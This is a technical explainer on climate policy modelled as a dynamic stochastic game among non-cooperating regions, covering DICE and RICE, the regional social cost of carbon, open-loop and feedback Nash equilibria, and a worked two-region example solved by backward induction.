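# Climate policy as a dynamic stochastic game: computing feedback Nash equilibria among non-cooperating regions

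## Why climate policy among countries is a game and not a planner's problem

A dynamic stochastic game is a mathematical model in which several decision-makers act repeatedly in a world that changes partly through their actions and partly by chance. Economists use such games to study climate policy because carbon dioxide mixes through a single atmosphere. A tonne emitted in any country adds to warming in all of them, but each government controls only the emissions from its own territory, and no world authority sets emissions for everyone. The usual prediction for a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Most quantitative work on climate policy instead starts from one imaginary planner who decides for the whole world. The game is easiest to understand by starting with that planner's problem and then dividing the decisions among separate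 governments.

### The planner's equation

An integrated assessment model joins an economy to a simplified climate to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus began developing around 1990. In DICE the world produces one good from capital and labour. Each period the decision-maker chooses how much output people consume and what share of emissions to eliminate. Output that goes to neither consumption nor abatement adds to the capital stock. The remaining emissions warm the planet, which reduces later output. The 2016 version describes the state of the world in each period with six variables: the capital stock, the carbon in the atmosphere, upper ocean and deep ocean, and the temperatures of air and ocean.

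In the latest version, described in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) estimate that damage would equal 3.1% of output at 3 °C of warming and 7.0% at 4.5 °C, although they calibrated the damage function only up to 4 °C. They estimate that eliminating emissions would cost 11% of output in 2020, falling to 2.7% by 2100.

DICE leaves out chance. The economist Yongyang Cai, of Ohio State University, has spent much of his career putting it back. Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, gives the general form of such a model as a Bellman equation:

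$$V_t(x_t)=\max_{a_t\in D_t(x_t)}\Big\{u_t(x_t,a_t)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[V_{t+1}(x_{t+1})\big]\Big\},\qquad x_{t+1}=f_t(x_t,a_t,\varepsilon_t).$$

- $x_t$ is the state: the quantities that describe the world at date $t$, such as capital, carbon in the air and temperature.
- $a_t$ lists the actions, for instance consumption and the rate of emission control, and $D_t(x_t)$ is the set of actions that the state permits.
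- $u_t$ is the welfare of the current period, and the discount factor $\beta$, slightly below 1, scales down welfare that arrives a period later.
- $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock, and the transition law $f_t$ turns today's state, actions and shock into tomorrow's state.
- $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over the shocks, given what the decision-maker knows at date $t$.
- $V_t$ is the value function: the best expected welfare obtainable from a given state onward.

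The equation sets the value of today's state equal to the highest attainable sum of today's welfare and the discounted value of tomorrow's state. Once $V_{t+1}$ is known, the problem reduces to a one-period choice. The modeller specifies a terminal value function $V_T$ for some distant last date and solves backward from there.

If the world has several regions, each a country or group of countries that acts as one decision-maker, the planner adds their welfare together in $u_t$, and $a_t$ lists all their actions. The solution to this planner's problem is the cooperative outcome. Achieving it requires an authority that can dictate every region's emissions and, in many versions, move resources across borders. Cai notes that the equation applies only to a social planner, and that regions that do not cooperate are playing a time-varying dynamic stochastic game.

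### Whose damage counts

The planner and a self-interested region disagree first of all about the price of a tonne. The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage from one more tonne emitted. In the notation above, with $M_t$ for carbon in the air and $K_t$ for capital, it is

$$\mathrm{SCC}_t=-\frac{\partial V_t/\partial M_t}{\partial V_t/\partial K_t}.$$

The social cost of carbon is the welfare lost from one more unit of carbon in the atmosphere, divided by the welfare gained from one more unit of capital, which converts the loss into money. The planner's best carbon tax equals the global social cost of carbon, as long as emission control has not reached its upper limit. A regional social cost of carbon counts only the damage to one region.

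Kotchen (2018), in *Which Social Cost of Carbon?*, shows what the difference does in the smallest possible model. Country $i$ emits $x_i$ and gains $B_i(x_i)$ from doing so, with each further tonne worth less than the last. Every tonne emitted anywhere costs the country $a_i$. The planner keeps cutting until the last tonne is worth as much to its emitter as the damage it does to everyone. A country acting alone stops when the last tonne is worth the damage it does at home:

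$$\text{planner: } B_i'(x_i)=a_1+\dots+a_n,\qquad\qquad \text{Nash equilibrium: } B_i'(x_i)=a_i.$$

Because $a_i$ is smaller than the sum, every country emits more in equilibrium than the planner would allow. Averaging three models, Kotchen estimates that the United States bears $4.24 of a global cost of $40 a tonne. The European Union has the biggest share, at nearly 14%, and South Africa bears less than 1%. So even the European Union, acting alone, would price carbon at about a seventh of the planner's price.

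According to *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (Agarwala and Tol, 2026), the official American estimate of the social cost of carbon fell from $43 to between $3 and $5 a tonne during Donald Trump's first term, when the Environmental Protection Agency switched from counting global damage to counting only domestic damage. A higher discount rate caused part of the drop.

Estimates of the global figure vary even more. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* estimates a mean of $185 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with a range from $44 to $413, while *Country-level social cost of carbon* (Ricke, Tavoni and colleagues, 2018) found a median of $417. Agarwala and Tol use $7 per tonne of carbon, or about $2 per tonne of carbon dioxide. They attribute their low figure mainly to the assumption that countries become less vulnerable as they grow richer, and they reject the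 damage estimates behind the $417 as misspecified. The argument for a game holds for any of these estimates because it depends on how the damage divides among countries, not on its total.

The planner's outcome can also leave some countries worse off. Kotchen splits the change in a country's welfare from moving to it into two parts. The country always gains from other countries' extra cuts and always loses, on net, from its own. When countries differ, the loss can exceed the gain. Total welfare rises, so the winners could compensate the losers, but someone would have to arrange the payments.

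### One Bellman equation per region

Kotchen's model simplifies the problem by assuming that damage is strictly proportional to emissions, so a country's best choice does not depend on what the others do. In DICE, damage rises with the square of temperature, so the harm from one more tonne depends on how warm the world will be, which depends on everyone's emissions for decades. A region therefore cannot work out its best policy without predicting the policies the others will follow.

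Let region $i$ control only its own actions $a_{t,i}$, and suppose that every other region $j$ follows a rule $\alpha_{t,j}(x_t)$, which gives its action as a function of the date and the current state. The single equation then becomes a system with one equation for each of the $n$ regions:

$$V_{t,i}(x_t)=\max_{a_{t,i}}\Big\{u_{t,i}(x_t,a_{t,i})+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[V_{t+1,i}(x_{t+1})\big]\Big\},\qquad i=1,\dots,n,$$

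$$x_{t+1}=f_t\big(x_t,\;a_{t,i},\;\alpha_{t,-i}(x_t),\;\varepsilon_t\big),$$

where $\alpha_{t,-i}$ stands for the rules of all regions except $i$. Cai, Brock and colleagues (2019), in *Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport*, solve a system of this kind for two regions, with a more elaborate treatment of risk.

Each region has its own value function, but all of these functions depend on the same state. Other regions affect region $i$ through their current emissions, which help determine $x_{t+1}$, and through their future rules, which affect $V_{t+1,i}$ because the welfare region $i$ can expect from tomorrow's state depends on how every region will react to it. Region 1's best rule depends on region 2's, which depends on region 1's, so no region's equation can be solved alone. *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games* (2025) describes the general task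 as solving a coupled system of dynamic programming equations. Once next period's value functions are known, the problem at each date and state reduces to a one-period game, called the stage game.

The regional social cost of carbon keeps its earlier form, with region $i$'s own value function and own capital in place of the planner's:

$$\mathrm{SCC}_{t,i}=-\frac{\partial V_{t,i}/\partial M_t}{\partial V_{t,i}/\partial K_{t,i}}.$$

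This ratio is the carbon tax a region would choose for itself in equilibrium, if its emission control is not at its limit.

### What makes the game dynamic, stochastic and time-varying

The game is dynamic because carbon and capital last beyond the year in which people emit or build them. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of carbon-cycle models in which about 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon is still in the air a century later. For a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes the share is 70%, because oceans and forests absorb less as they fill up. One region's emissions therefore make another region's emissions stay in the air longer. Capital also links the periods, because investment in one year raises output in later years.

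Chance enters through the climate and the economy. A tipping event is an irreversible change in the climate system, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, whose date nobody knows but whose probability rises with temperature. DSICE, a stochastic extension of DICE that Cai built with Kenneth Judd and Thomas Lontzek, gives the probability of tipping in a given period as

$$p_t=1-\exp\big(-\lambda\max\{0,\;T_t-\underline{T}\}\big),$$

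where $T_t$ is the temperature of the air, $\underline{T}$ is a level below which tipping cannot happen, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the risk grows above it. The economic shocks in DSICE multiply productivity by a random factor with persistent growth, so that a bad year tends to bring further bad years.

These shocks change the level of the social cost of carbon as well as making it uncertain. In DSICE, the threat of a single tipping event keeps the social cost well above its deterministic level. When the event occurs, the social cost drops immediately, even though the damage has hardly begun, because the event can no longer be prevented. With five interacting tipping risks, the initial social cost rises nearly eightfold, and crossing one threshold can raise it further by making the others more likely. Analysts sometimes approximate uncertainty by solving a deterministic model many times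 with different parameter values and averaging the results. Cai warns that this can give very biased answers. The decision-maker in each run knows the future and so takes no precautions against uncertain events.

The game is time-varying because population, productivity and technology follow trends set outside the model. In the latest DICE, emissions per unit of output initially fall by 1.5% a year, and the cost of the technology that could replace all fossil fuels falls by 1% a year until 2050 and by 0.1% a year after that. The same capital stock and temperature would lead to different policies in 2030 and 2080, so every function in the system has a subscript $t$, and a solution is a long sequence of value functions and policy rules, one set per date.

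### Fixed paths and feedback rules

The system above assumes that regions observe the state before they act. In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, each region instead commits at the first date to a whole path of actions that depends only on the date and the initial state, and each path is the best reply to the paths of the others. In a feedback Nash equilibrium, also called a Markov perfect equilibrium, each region chooses a feedback strategy, which is a rule that gives an action for every date and every possible state. No region can gain by deviating from its rule at any date or in any state, including states that the equilibrium would never reach.

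The distinction between a plan and a rule makes no difference for a lone planner in a world without chance, because the best plan and the best rule lead to the same actions. It does matter among several players, and de Zeeuw (2024) shows why in *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications* with a small example from 1969. Two players each choose 0 or 1 in each of two stages, and each wants to keep its own total cost low. Their first choices determine which of three states they face in the second stage.

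| First choices (player 1, player 2) | First-stage costs | State reached | Equilibrium choices in that state | Second-stage costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (4, 1) |
| (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (5, 0) | 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 3) |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) | 3 | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

In the open-loop equilibrium, player 1 commits to playing 1 twice and player 2 commits to playing 0 twice. They pass through state 1, and their total costs are 3 and 2. If an accident puts them in state 2 instead, player 2's cost is 4 if it keeps to 0 but only 3 if it switches to 1. In state 3, player 1's cost is 4 if it keeps to its plan and 2 if it switches. The committed actions are therefore an equilibrium only along the path the players expected.

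We find the feedback equilibrium by starting from the second stage. Player 1 foresees that player 2 will choose 1 in state 2. Opening with 0 against player 2's 0 would then cost player 1 a total of 2, less than the 3 under the commitments, so the open-loop arrangement fails. The players choose 0 and 1, reach state 3, and each incur a cost of 4. Their rules remain best replies in any state they reach by accident, but both players are worse off than if they could bind themselves.

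A plan is weakly time consistent if it still holds up when everything goes as expected, and strongly time consistent if it holds up from any state. *On the Volatility of Optimal Control Policies* (2020) explains that only strong time consistency guarantees an equilibrium in every continuation of the game. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer the feedback solution, since the open-loop one is "not robust against unexpected changes" in the state. A tipping event is such a change. An open-loop region keeps following an emission path drawn up to prevent a collapse even after the collapse has happened and the path has lost its main purpose. Feedback rules protect against any surprise that shows up in the state, but not against one the modeller left out, such as a technology absent from the equations.

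Feedback also alters incentives before any shock occurs. If other regions will cut emissions when carbon is high, a region that emits an extra tonne today can expect them to offset part of it later. De Zeeuw says this is why, in a standard pollution game, the simplest feedback equilibrium is further from the cooperative outcome than the open-loop equilibrium.

Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, likens the open-loop equilibrium to an agreement in which regions commit at the outset to a future path of emissions. He associates the feedback equilibrium with the Paris Agreement of 2015 and the Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021, under which countries volunteer their own emission pledges and can revise them as conditions change. The comparison is loose, because a region in an open-loop equilibrium commits to a path chosen in its own interest, whereas negotiators of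 a binding treaty would presumably aim for something closer to the planner's outcome. With Khyati Malik and Hyeseon Shin, Cai has also modelled the Paris and Glasgow pledges as commitments that countries honour, and solved that model for an open-loop equilibrium.

### Policy between the poles, and outside them

Cai and colleagues describe the planner's solution and the non-cooperative equilibrium as opposite extremes, and few real governments match either. Kotchen gives self-interested reasons for countries to move away from the non-cooperative equilibrium. Pricing carbon at its full global cost can be in a country's own interest if it expects others to respond to its cuts with cuts of their own, or if the same countries interact repeatedly and can punish a defector. He also finds that every country would prefer a common world carbon price above that country's own domestic cost, although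 some would set it below the true global cost and others above.

Countries can also cooperate partially. In *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), the members of a coalition maximise their joint welfare while each outsider maximises its own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers simulations in which software agents trained by trial and error represent the regions. In these simulations, a climate club that enforced its rules with border tariffs sustained itself in the configurations tested.

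Cooperation can also fail without binding transfers between regions. In the aviation policy model in *Competing firms, competing regulators* (2026), a single global regime is the most efficient arrangement, but regions have reason to leave it without such transfers. At the baseline social cost of carbon, Europe must compensate North America. At 30% of that value, North America must instead pay Europe between €8.45 billion and €10.82 billion a year. Governments that disagree about the social cost of carbon would therefore also disagree about who should pay whom.

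Climate policy can also be weaker than in the Nash equilibrium. Agarwala and Tol report that the second Trump administration told federal agencies to ignore the social cost of carbon unless a statute explicitly requires it. A government that follows such an instruction ignores even the climate damage within its own borders, which a self-interested region in the model always counts.

The Nash outcome depends partly on how the modeller divides the world into regions. Each region counts all the damage inside its borders, so merging countries into one region assumes that they already cooperate. In a two-region model, each region internalises a large part of the global damage. A model with a separate decision-maker for every country would give much lower carbon taxes, even with the same climate and economy.

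## A two-region carbon game solved backward by hand

With two regions, two periods and simple payoffs, the system of Bellman equations can be solved by hand. We can also solve the same game for the planner's solution and the open-loop equilibrium. Comparing the three solutions splits the welfare loss from not cooperating into the part that arises under open-loop strategies and the change due to feedback strategies.

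### The game

Two identical regions share one stock of carbon, $S$, which starts at zero. In each period $t=1,2$, region $i$ chooses its emissions $e_{t,i}$, and the stock grows by the total:

$$S_{t+1}=S_t+e_{t,1}+e_{t,2},\qquad S_1=0.$$

Nothing decays. In each period region $i$ receives

$$e_{t,i}-\tfrac12 e_{t,i}^2-\tfrac18 S_t^2,$$

and after the second period it receives a final payoff of $-S_3^2/8$, which is the terminal value function of this game. Neither region discounts the future.

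The value of an additional unit of emissions to the region that emits it falls from 1 for the first unit to $1-e$ for the last, so a carbon tax of $1-e$ would lead firms to emit exactly $e$. One more unit of carbon reduces each region's payoff by $S/4$ in every period in which it is present. A government that ignored climate damage would set $e=1$ in both periods. If both governments did so, the stock would reach 4 and each region's payoff would be $-1.5$.

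### The last period

Backward solution starts in period 2, with the stock at some level $S$ that the first period has left behind. Region 1 takes region 2's emissions as given and maximises

$$e_{2,1}-\tfrac12 e_{2,1}^2-\tfrac18 S^2-\tfrac18\,(S+e_{2,1}+e_{2,2})^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $e_{2,1}$ to zero gives the first-order condition, which says that the last unit emitted is worth exactly the damage it does at home:

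$$1-e_{2,1}=\tfrac14\,(S+e_{2,1}+e_{2,2}).$$

The payoff is a downward-opening parabola in $e_{2,1}$, so this condition picks out the maximum. Rearranged, it gives region 1's best reply, $e_{2,1}=(4-S-e_{2,2})/5$. Region 2 has the mirror image. The two lines cross once, at equal emissions, so the stage game has a single equilibrium for every $S$:

$$e_2(S)=\frac23-\frac S6.$$

This is a feedback strategy. Each region emits less when it finds more carbon in the air, by one sixth of a unit for each extra unit of stock. Putting the rule back into the payoff gives the value function of either region at the start of period 2:

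$$V(S)=\frac29-\frac{5S}{18}-\frac{7S^2}{36}.$$

### The first period

The first period is now a one-period game too. The stock is zero, so there is no damage yet, and region 1 maximises $e_{1,1}-e_{1,1}^2/2+V(e_{1,1}+e_{1,2})$. Its first-order condition is

$$1-e_{1,1}=-V'(e_{1,1}+e_{1,2})=\frac{5}{18}+\frac{7}{18}\,(e_{1,1}+e_{1,2}).$$

With equal emissions this gives $e_1=13/32$. The stock rises to $13/16$, so the second-period rule gives $e_2=17/32$ and the final stock is $1.875$.

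In the open-loop equilibrium, each region takes both of the other's emission levels as fixed. A unit emitted in period 1 does damage through $S_2$ and $S_3$, a unit emitted in period 2 only through $S_3$, so the conditions are

$$1-e_1=\tfrac14 S_2+\tfrac14 S_3,\qquad 1-e_2=\tfrac14 S_3.$$

With $S_2=2e_1$ and $S_3=2e_1+2e_2$, the solution is $e_1=4/11$ and $e_2=6/11$. The planner counts the damage in both regions, so each $\tfrac14$ becomes $\tfrac12$, and the solution is $e_1=0.2$ and $e_2=0.4$.

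| Solution | Emissions per region, period 1 | Emissions per region, period 2 | Final stock | Payoff per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.200 | 0.400 | 1.200 | 0.300 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 0.364 | 0.545 | 1.818 | 0.215 |
| Feedback equilibrium | 0.406 | 0.531 | 1.875 | 0.192 |
| No climate policy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4.000 | −1.500 |

Even without cooperation, the regions do far better than they would with no policy, because each still protects itself. In *International aspects of pollution control* (1992), van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw found the same ordering in a richer model, with pollution under non-cooperating governments falling between the unregulated market outcome and the planner's. They also found that emission charges are lower and pollution is higher when governments cannot commit in advance. In the two-period game, the first-period tax is 0.8 for the planner, 0.636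 in the open-loop equilibrium and 0.594 in the feedback equilibrium.

### Why the ability to react raises emissions

Each region is 0.108 worse off in the feedback equilibrium than in the planner's outcome. About four fifths of that loss already occurs in the open-loop equilibrium, because each region ignores the damage to the other. The rest comes from how each region expects the other to react.

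Suppose region 1 emits one more unit in period 1. If region 2's later emissions were fixed, the unit would raise both $S_2$ and $S_3$ by one. At the feedback equilibrium that would cost region 1

$$\tfrac14 S_2+\tfrac14 S_3=0.203+0.469=0.672.$$

But region 2 follows the rule $e_2=2/3-S/6$, so it cuts its emissions by one sixth of a unit for each extra unit of stock. That saves region 1 one sixth of $0.469$, or $0.078$, and the cost of the extra unit falls to $0.594$. Region 1 will also cut its own emissions in period 2, but this saves nothing more to first order, because those emissions were already optimal.

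Starting from the open-loop plans, each region has an incentive to emit more in period 1 because it expects the other to respond by emitting less in period 2. Both therefore raise first-period emissions by 0.043, which leaves more carbon in the air than under the open-loop plans. Each then cuts its second-period emissions by only 0.014.

With linear rules, the gap de Zeeuw describes between the open-loop and feedback equilibria appears whenever there is more than one country. Its size depends on the slope of the rule. If damage were proportional to the stock, as in Kotchen's model, the slope would be zero and the two equilibria would coincide.

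### Random shocks that leave the rules alone

Now let the stock also move by chance. Add to each transition an independent shock $\varepsilon_t$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$S_{t+1}=S_t+e_{t,1}+e_{t,2}+\varepsilon_t.$$

In period 2 the expected final payoff is $-\tfrac18(S+e_{2,1}+e_{2,2})^2-\tfrac18\sigma^2$. The new term does not contain emissions, so it drops out of the first-order condition and the rule stays at $2/3-S/6$. In period 1 the expected value of the next state is $V(S_2)-\tfrac{7}{36}\sigma^2$, where $S_2$ is now the stock before the shock, and again the new term is a constant. Each region's value falls by

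$$\frac{\sigma^2}{8}+\frac{7\sigma^2}{36}=\frac{23\,\sigma^2}{72},$$

and emissions in any given state do not change at all.

The reason is that the payoffs are quadratic, which makes the marginal cost of emissions linear in the stock. A shock that raises the stock raises the marginal cost by as much as an equal downward shock lowers it, so the expected marginal cost, which determines the choice of emissions, doesn't change. Economists call this property certainty equivalence. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a lecture on results that Herbert Simon and Henri Theil published in 1956 and 1957, states it for a single decision-maker with quadratic payoffs and a linear law of motion: the variance of the shocks affects the level of the value function but not the decision rule. The property carries over to this game because the other region's rule is linear in the stock, so each region faces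 a problem of the same form.

The shocks change the comparison between equilibria. Regions that have committed to fixed paths cannot respond to a first-period shock, so the whole shock remains in the final stock, and their expected payoff falls by $27\sigma^2/72$. Regions that follow feedback rules each cut emissions by a sixth of any upward shock, so two thirds of it remains. When the standard deviation $\sigma$ is above about 0.64, roughly a third of the final stock, the gain from this flexibility exceeds the loss from the strategic effect, and the feedback equilibrium gives each region the higher expected payoff.

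Certainty equivalence also requires that emissions can take any value the rule gives. When the stock is above 4, the rule $2/3-S/6$ gives negative emissions, which means taking carbon out of the air. If regions cannot do that, the value function is no longer a single parabola and the argument fails. Franz Wirl faced this problem in *Tragedy of the Commons in a Stochastic Game of a Stock Externality* (2008), where the stock drifts randomly in continuous time. He obtained an explicit solution when countries can clean up past pollution, but needed other methods when they cannot.

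### A tipping risk that changes them

Suppose instead that a tipping event may occur at the end of period 2 and cause each region a fixed loss of 1. If its probability were a constant 10%, each region's expected loss would be 0.1 whatever it did, so the rules would again stay the same.

If the probability rises with the stock, a region can reduce the danger by emitting less. Take a probability of $0.1\,S_3$, which would be about 19% at a stock of 1.875. Each extra unit of carbon now costs a region a further 0.1 in expected loss, and the last-period rule becomes

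$$e_2(S)=0.6-\frac S6,$$

which is lower by one fifteenth at every stock. The planner counts the loss in both regions and makes a larger cut, from $\tfrac12-\tfrac S4$ to $0.4-\tfrac S4$.

This version remains solvable by hand only because the probability is a straight line, which cannot continue forever, since no probability exceeds 1. With the exponential form that DSICE uses, here written as $p=1-\exp(-\lambda S_3)$ with no threshold, the first-order condition for a loss $L$ is

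$$1-e_{2}=\tfrac14 S_3+\lambda L\exp(-\lambda S_3),\qquad S_3=S+2e_2.$$

Emissions now appear both on their own and inside the exponential, so the emission rule is nonlinear, the value function is no longer quadratic, and the variance of an added shock would affect emissions. The last term also shrinks as the stock grows, because there is less left to save once tipping is likely. Where it shrinks fast enough to outweigh the rise in ordinary damage, regions emit more at a higher stock, and the strategic effect changes sign.

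Simon Elgersma ran into the same obstacle in a continuous-time game between two countries (*Mitigation, Adaptation and Cooperation in Response to Climate Disaster*, 2024). The chance of disaster per unit of time is $\lambda P^2+\gamma$, where $P$ is the pollution stock, and countries can either cut emissions or invest in local protection such as dikes. The game has an exact solution after the disaster, but for the period before it Elgersma had to solve the Bellman equations numerically, by fitting the value functions at chosen states. When $\lambda=0$, countries cannot influence the risk, and the decision to invest in protection does not depend on the pollution stock. When $\lambda$ is positive, protection weakens the incentive to cut emissions, especially when the countries do not cooperate, because dikes protect only the country that builds them while emission cuts help both.

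An event whose probability nobody can influence can also change countries' emission rules if it changes the harm done by each further unit of carbon. Bruno Nkuiya showed this in *International Emission Strategies under the Threat of a Sudden Jump in Damages* (2011). In his model, the damage coefficient jumps permanently from $\theta$ to $\theta+m$ at a random date, with a constant chance per unit of time. When countries are restricted to linear rules, they emit less before the jump than they would without the threat, because the carbon they leave in the air will do more harm after it.

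The game can sometimes still be solved by hand when the probability depends on the stock. La Torre, Marsiglio and Privileggi, in *A Game of Transboundary Pollution under Endogenous Ecological Uncertainty* (2025), make damage proportional to the stock and choose the probability function so that next period's expected stock is a linear function of today's. Each country then emits a constant amount $\alpha-\Omega$, where $\alpha$ is the value of the first unit emitted and $\Omega$ is the expected future damage to that country from one more unit. A planner would have each country emit $\alpha-2\Omega$. These formulas depend on the special shape of the probability function and usually no longer hold when the tipping risk is more realistic.

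### Many equilibria when there is no last period

The two-period game has only one feedback equilibrium, because the final payoff is known and each stage game has one solution. *Optimal Modified Feedback Strategies in LQ Games under Control Imperfections* (2025) gives general conditions under which a two-player game with quadratic costs, linear dynamics and a fixed last date has exactly one feedback equilibrium. Without a last date, a game can have more than one, and the classic example is a pollution game.

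In *International Pollution Control* (1991), a working paper that became a much-cited article in 1993, Engelbert Dockner and Ngo Van Long study two countries that emit forever. Country $i$ maximises

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\Big[A E_i-\tfrac12E_i^2-\tfrac s2P^2\Big]dt,\qquad \dot P=E_1+E_2-kP,$$

where $E_i$ is its emission rate, $r$ the discount rate and $k$ the rate at which nature removes the pollution stock $P$. With $A=1$ and $s=\tfrac14$ the payoffs are those of the two-period game.

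When each country follows a linear rule, there is one stable equilibrium. The long-run stock is higher than under cooperation, partly because of the same strategic effect.

Dockner and Van Long then allow curved rules, and find a continuum of further equilibria. Any long-run stock strictly between

$$\frac{2A(k+2r)}{k(k+2r)+4s}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2A}{k}$$

can be the resting point of one of them. The upper limit is the stock that would result if neither country cared about pollution. The lower limit approaches the cooperative stock, $2A(r+k)/\big(k(r+k)+4s\big)$, as the discount rate goes to zero. The table applies these formulas, with de Zeeuw's for the open-loop case, to $A=1$, $s=\tfrac14$ and $k=\tfrac12$.

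| Discount rate $r$ | Cooperation | Lowest stock with curved rules | Open-loop | Straight-line feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.35 | 1.61 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.12 |

In the equilibria near the lower limit, emissions rise with the stock around the resting point. A country that emits an extra tonne therefore expects the other to respond by emitting more, rather than less. The strategic effect that raised emissions in the two-period game now restrains them, without a treaty or explicit threat of punishment. De Zeeuw reports similarly near-cooperative outcomes in the management of a shared lake.

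The result applies less widely than the table suggests. Rubio and Casino point out in *A note on cooperative versus non-cooperative strategies in international pollution control* (2002) that it requires the initial stock to be above the efficient level, so that pollution falls along the equilibrium path. It therefore doesn't apply when pollution is still building toward its long-run level. De Zeeuw adds that the best of the curved rules also fails if the initial stock is too high.

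The countries must also settle on the same rule out of uncountably many. Dockner and Van Long give this as one reason not to read their result as a case for laissez-faire. Their other reasons include the model's assumptions of perfect symmetry, complete information and no uncertainty. The predictions become even less definite when damages might jump. In his later article, *Transboundary pollution game with potential shift in damages* (2015), Nkuiya finds that with non-linear strategies this prospect may either lower or raise emissions, depending on the equilibrium.

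Dockner and Van Long attribute the multiple equilibria to the infinite horizon and the lack of a condition on the value function in the far future. In continuous time, de Zeeuw explains, the Bellman equation is a differential equation for the value function, and it has many solutions without a boundary condition. In the two-period game, the final payoff $-S_3^2/8$ is the boundary condition. Numerical models of climate policy use a terminal value function as theirs, so the modeller's choice of that function helps determine which equilibrium the computer finds.

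## Regions that commit to emission paths: RICE and a model of damage to growth

The two-period game has a single state variable, the stock of carbon. A regional climate model needs several variables for the climate alone and a capital stock for each region. Solving it backward requires computing every region's value function for every combination of values those variables might take. Many economists have therefore settled for the open-loop equilibrium, which they can compute without these value functions.

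### Iterated best response

The usual method, called iterated best response, has four steps:

1. Guess a path of emissions for every region, from the first date to the last. The cooperative outcome is a common starting guess.
2. For each region, hold the other regions' paths fixed and find the path that maximises its own welfare.
3. Move each region's guessed path part of the way toward its new best path. If $E^{(k)}_{t,i}$ is region $i$'s guessed emissions at date $t$ in round $k$, $E^*_{t,i}$ its best reply, and $\omega$ a weight between 0 and 1, the next guess is
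$$E^{(k+1)}_{t,i}=\omega E^{*}_{t,i}+(1-\omega)E^{(k)}_{t,i}.$$
4. Return to step 2 until the paths stop moving.

Once they stop, each region's path is the best reply to all the others, which is what an open-loop equilibrium requires.

The two-period game shows why the averaging in step 3 helps. If both regions start from the planner's emissions, 0.200 and then 0.400, the best reply is 0.434 and then 0.593. This is above the equilibrium values of 0.364 and 0.545 because a region that expects little carbon from its neighbour finds its own emissions less harmful. Without averaging, both regions adopt this reply in full, so the next reply is too low, at 0.335 and 0.527, and the one after that is slightly too high. The errors change sign and shrink by about 60% each round. With $\omega=0.5$, the guesses rise to the equilibrium without overshooting.

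With more regions, full replacement can fail to converge, because each region responds to the total emissions of the others and all of them overshoot together. With four regions of this kind, the error grows by about 19% a round, and a weight of one half on the new replies restores convergence. With twelve regions, one half is too large, but 0.1 works. Published models use similar weights: *Climate Change Impact on Economic Growth* (Cai, Brock and Xepapadeas, 2023) uses 0.5 for two regions, and *Dynamics of Global Emission Permit Prices and Regional Social Cost of Carbon* (Cai, Malik and Shin, 2023) uses 0.1 for twelve.

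The method takes little computation because each problem in step 2 has the same form as DICE, with one decision-maker, one path and no uncertainty. A standard optimisation program can solve it directly, computing the state of the world only along that path. The method also solves each region's maximisation problem, whereas the alternative is to solve the equilibrium conditions of all regions at once. Cai warns that in a dynamic game these conditions may be necessary but not sufficient.

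A feedback solution takes far more computation. The model of Cai, Brock and Xepapadeas has 29 state variables and runs for 500 years. A grid with only two values for each variable would have $2^{29}$ nodes, or about 537 million, for every year, with a stage game between the regions to solve at each node. Better-chosen grids need far fewer nodes, but Cai, Brock and Xepapadeas still concluded that a feedback solution would take supercomputer time they did not have. The value functions also have kinks, which are hard to approximate, because a region cannot cut its emissions by more than 100%.

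Fixing the emission paths saves computation, but it leaves out both the regions' responses to shocks and the strategic effect seen in the two-period game. Iterated best response is also not guaranteed to converge in general, and if the game has several open-loop equilibria, it finds at most one.

### RICE with selfish regions

Cai, Brock and Xepapadeas credit the method to William Nordhaus and Zili Yang, who introduced the Regional Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, or RICE, in 1996. RICE divides the DICE economy into regions that share one climate but have their own capital, productivity, abatement costs and damage. The 1996 version has six regions, and Nordhaus and Yang used it to compare the cooperative outcome with an open-loop equilibrium. Nordhaus's 2010 version has 12 regions and only a cooperative solution. Yang's 2023 version allows up to 16 regions and, according to Cai,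 includes the open-loop equilibrium again.

Chen and Shi (2022), in *How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies*, write the 12-region version as a dynamic game. Its state has 17 variables: two temperatures, three carbon stocks and twelve capital stocks. In each five-year period, a region chooses what share of its output to save and what share of its emissions to eliminate. The game starts in 2020 and lasts 600 years. In the model, warming of 2 °C costs Russia 0.46% of its output, the United States 0.56% and India 1.55%.

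As a benchmark, Chen and Shi compute a cooperative outcome in which the planner maximises a weighted sum of regional welfare. RICE uses Negishi weights, which are larger for regions where an extra dollar of consumption adds less to welfare. An extra dollar then counts about equally everywhere, so the planner has little reason to redistribute from rich to poor. Chen and Shi also tried putting almost all the weight on the developed regions, and then almost all on the developing ones. Warming in the final year stayed between 2.8 °C and 3.3 °C under all these weights.

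Chen and Shi then ran iterated best response from the cooperative outcome, with every region adopting its best reply in full. After about five rounds the paths had almost stopped changing. Adopting the full reply probably works with twelve regions here because the damages are so small that a region's best path hardly depends on what the others emit. Chen and Shi suggest that governments could negotiate in the same way, by publishing their plans, seeing everyone else's and revising.

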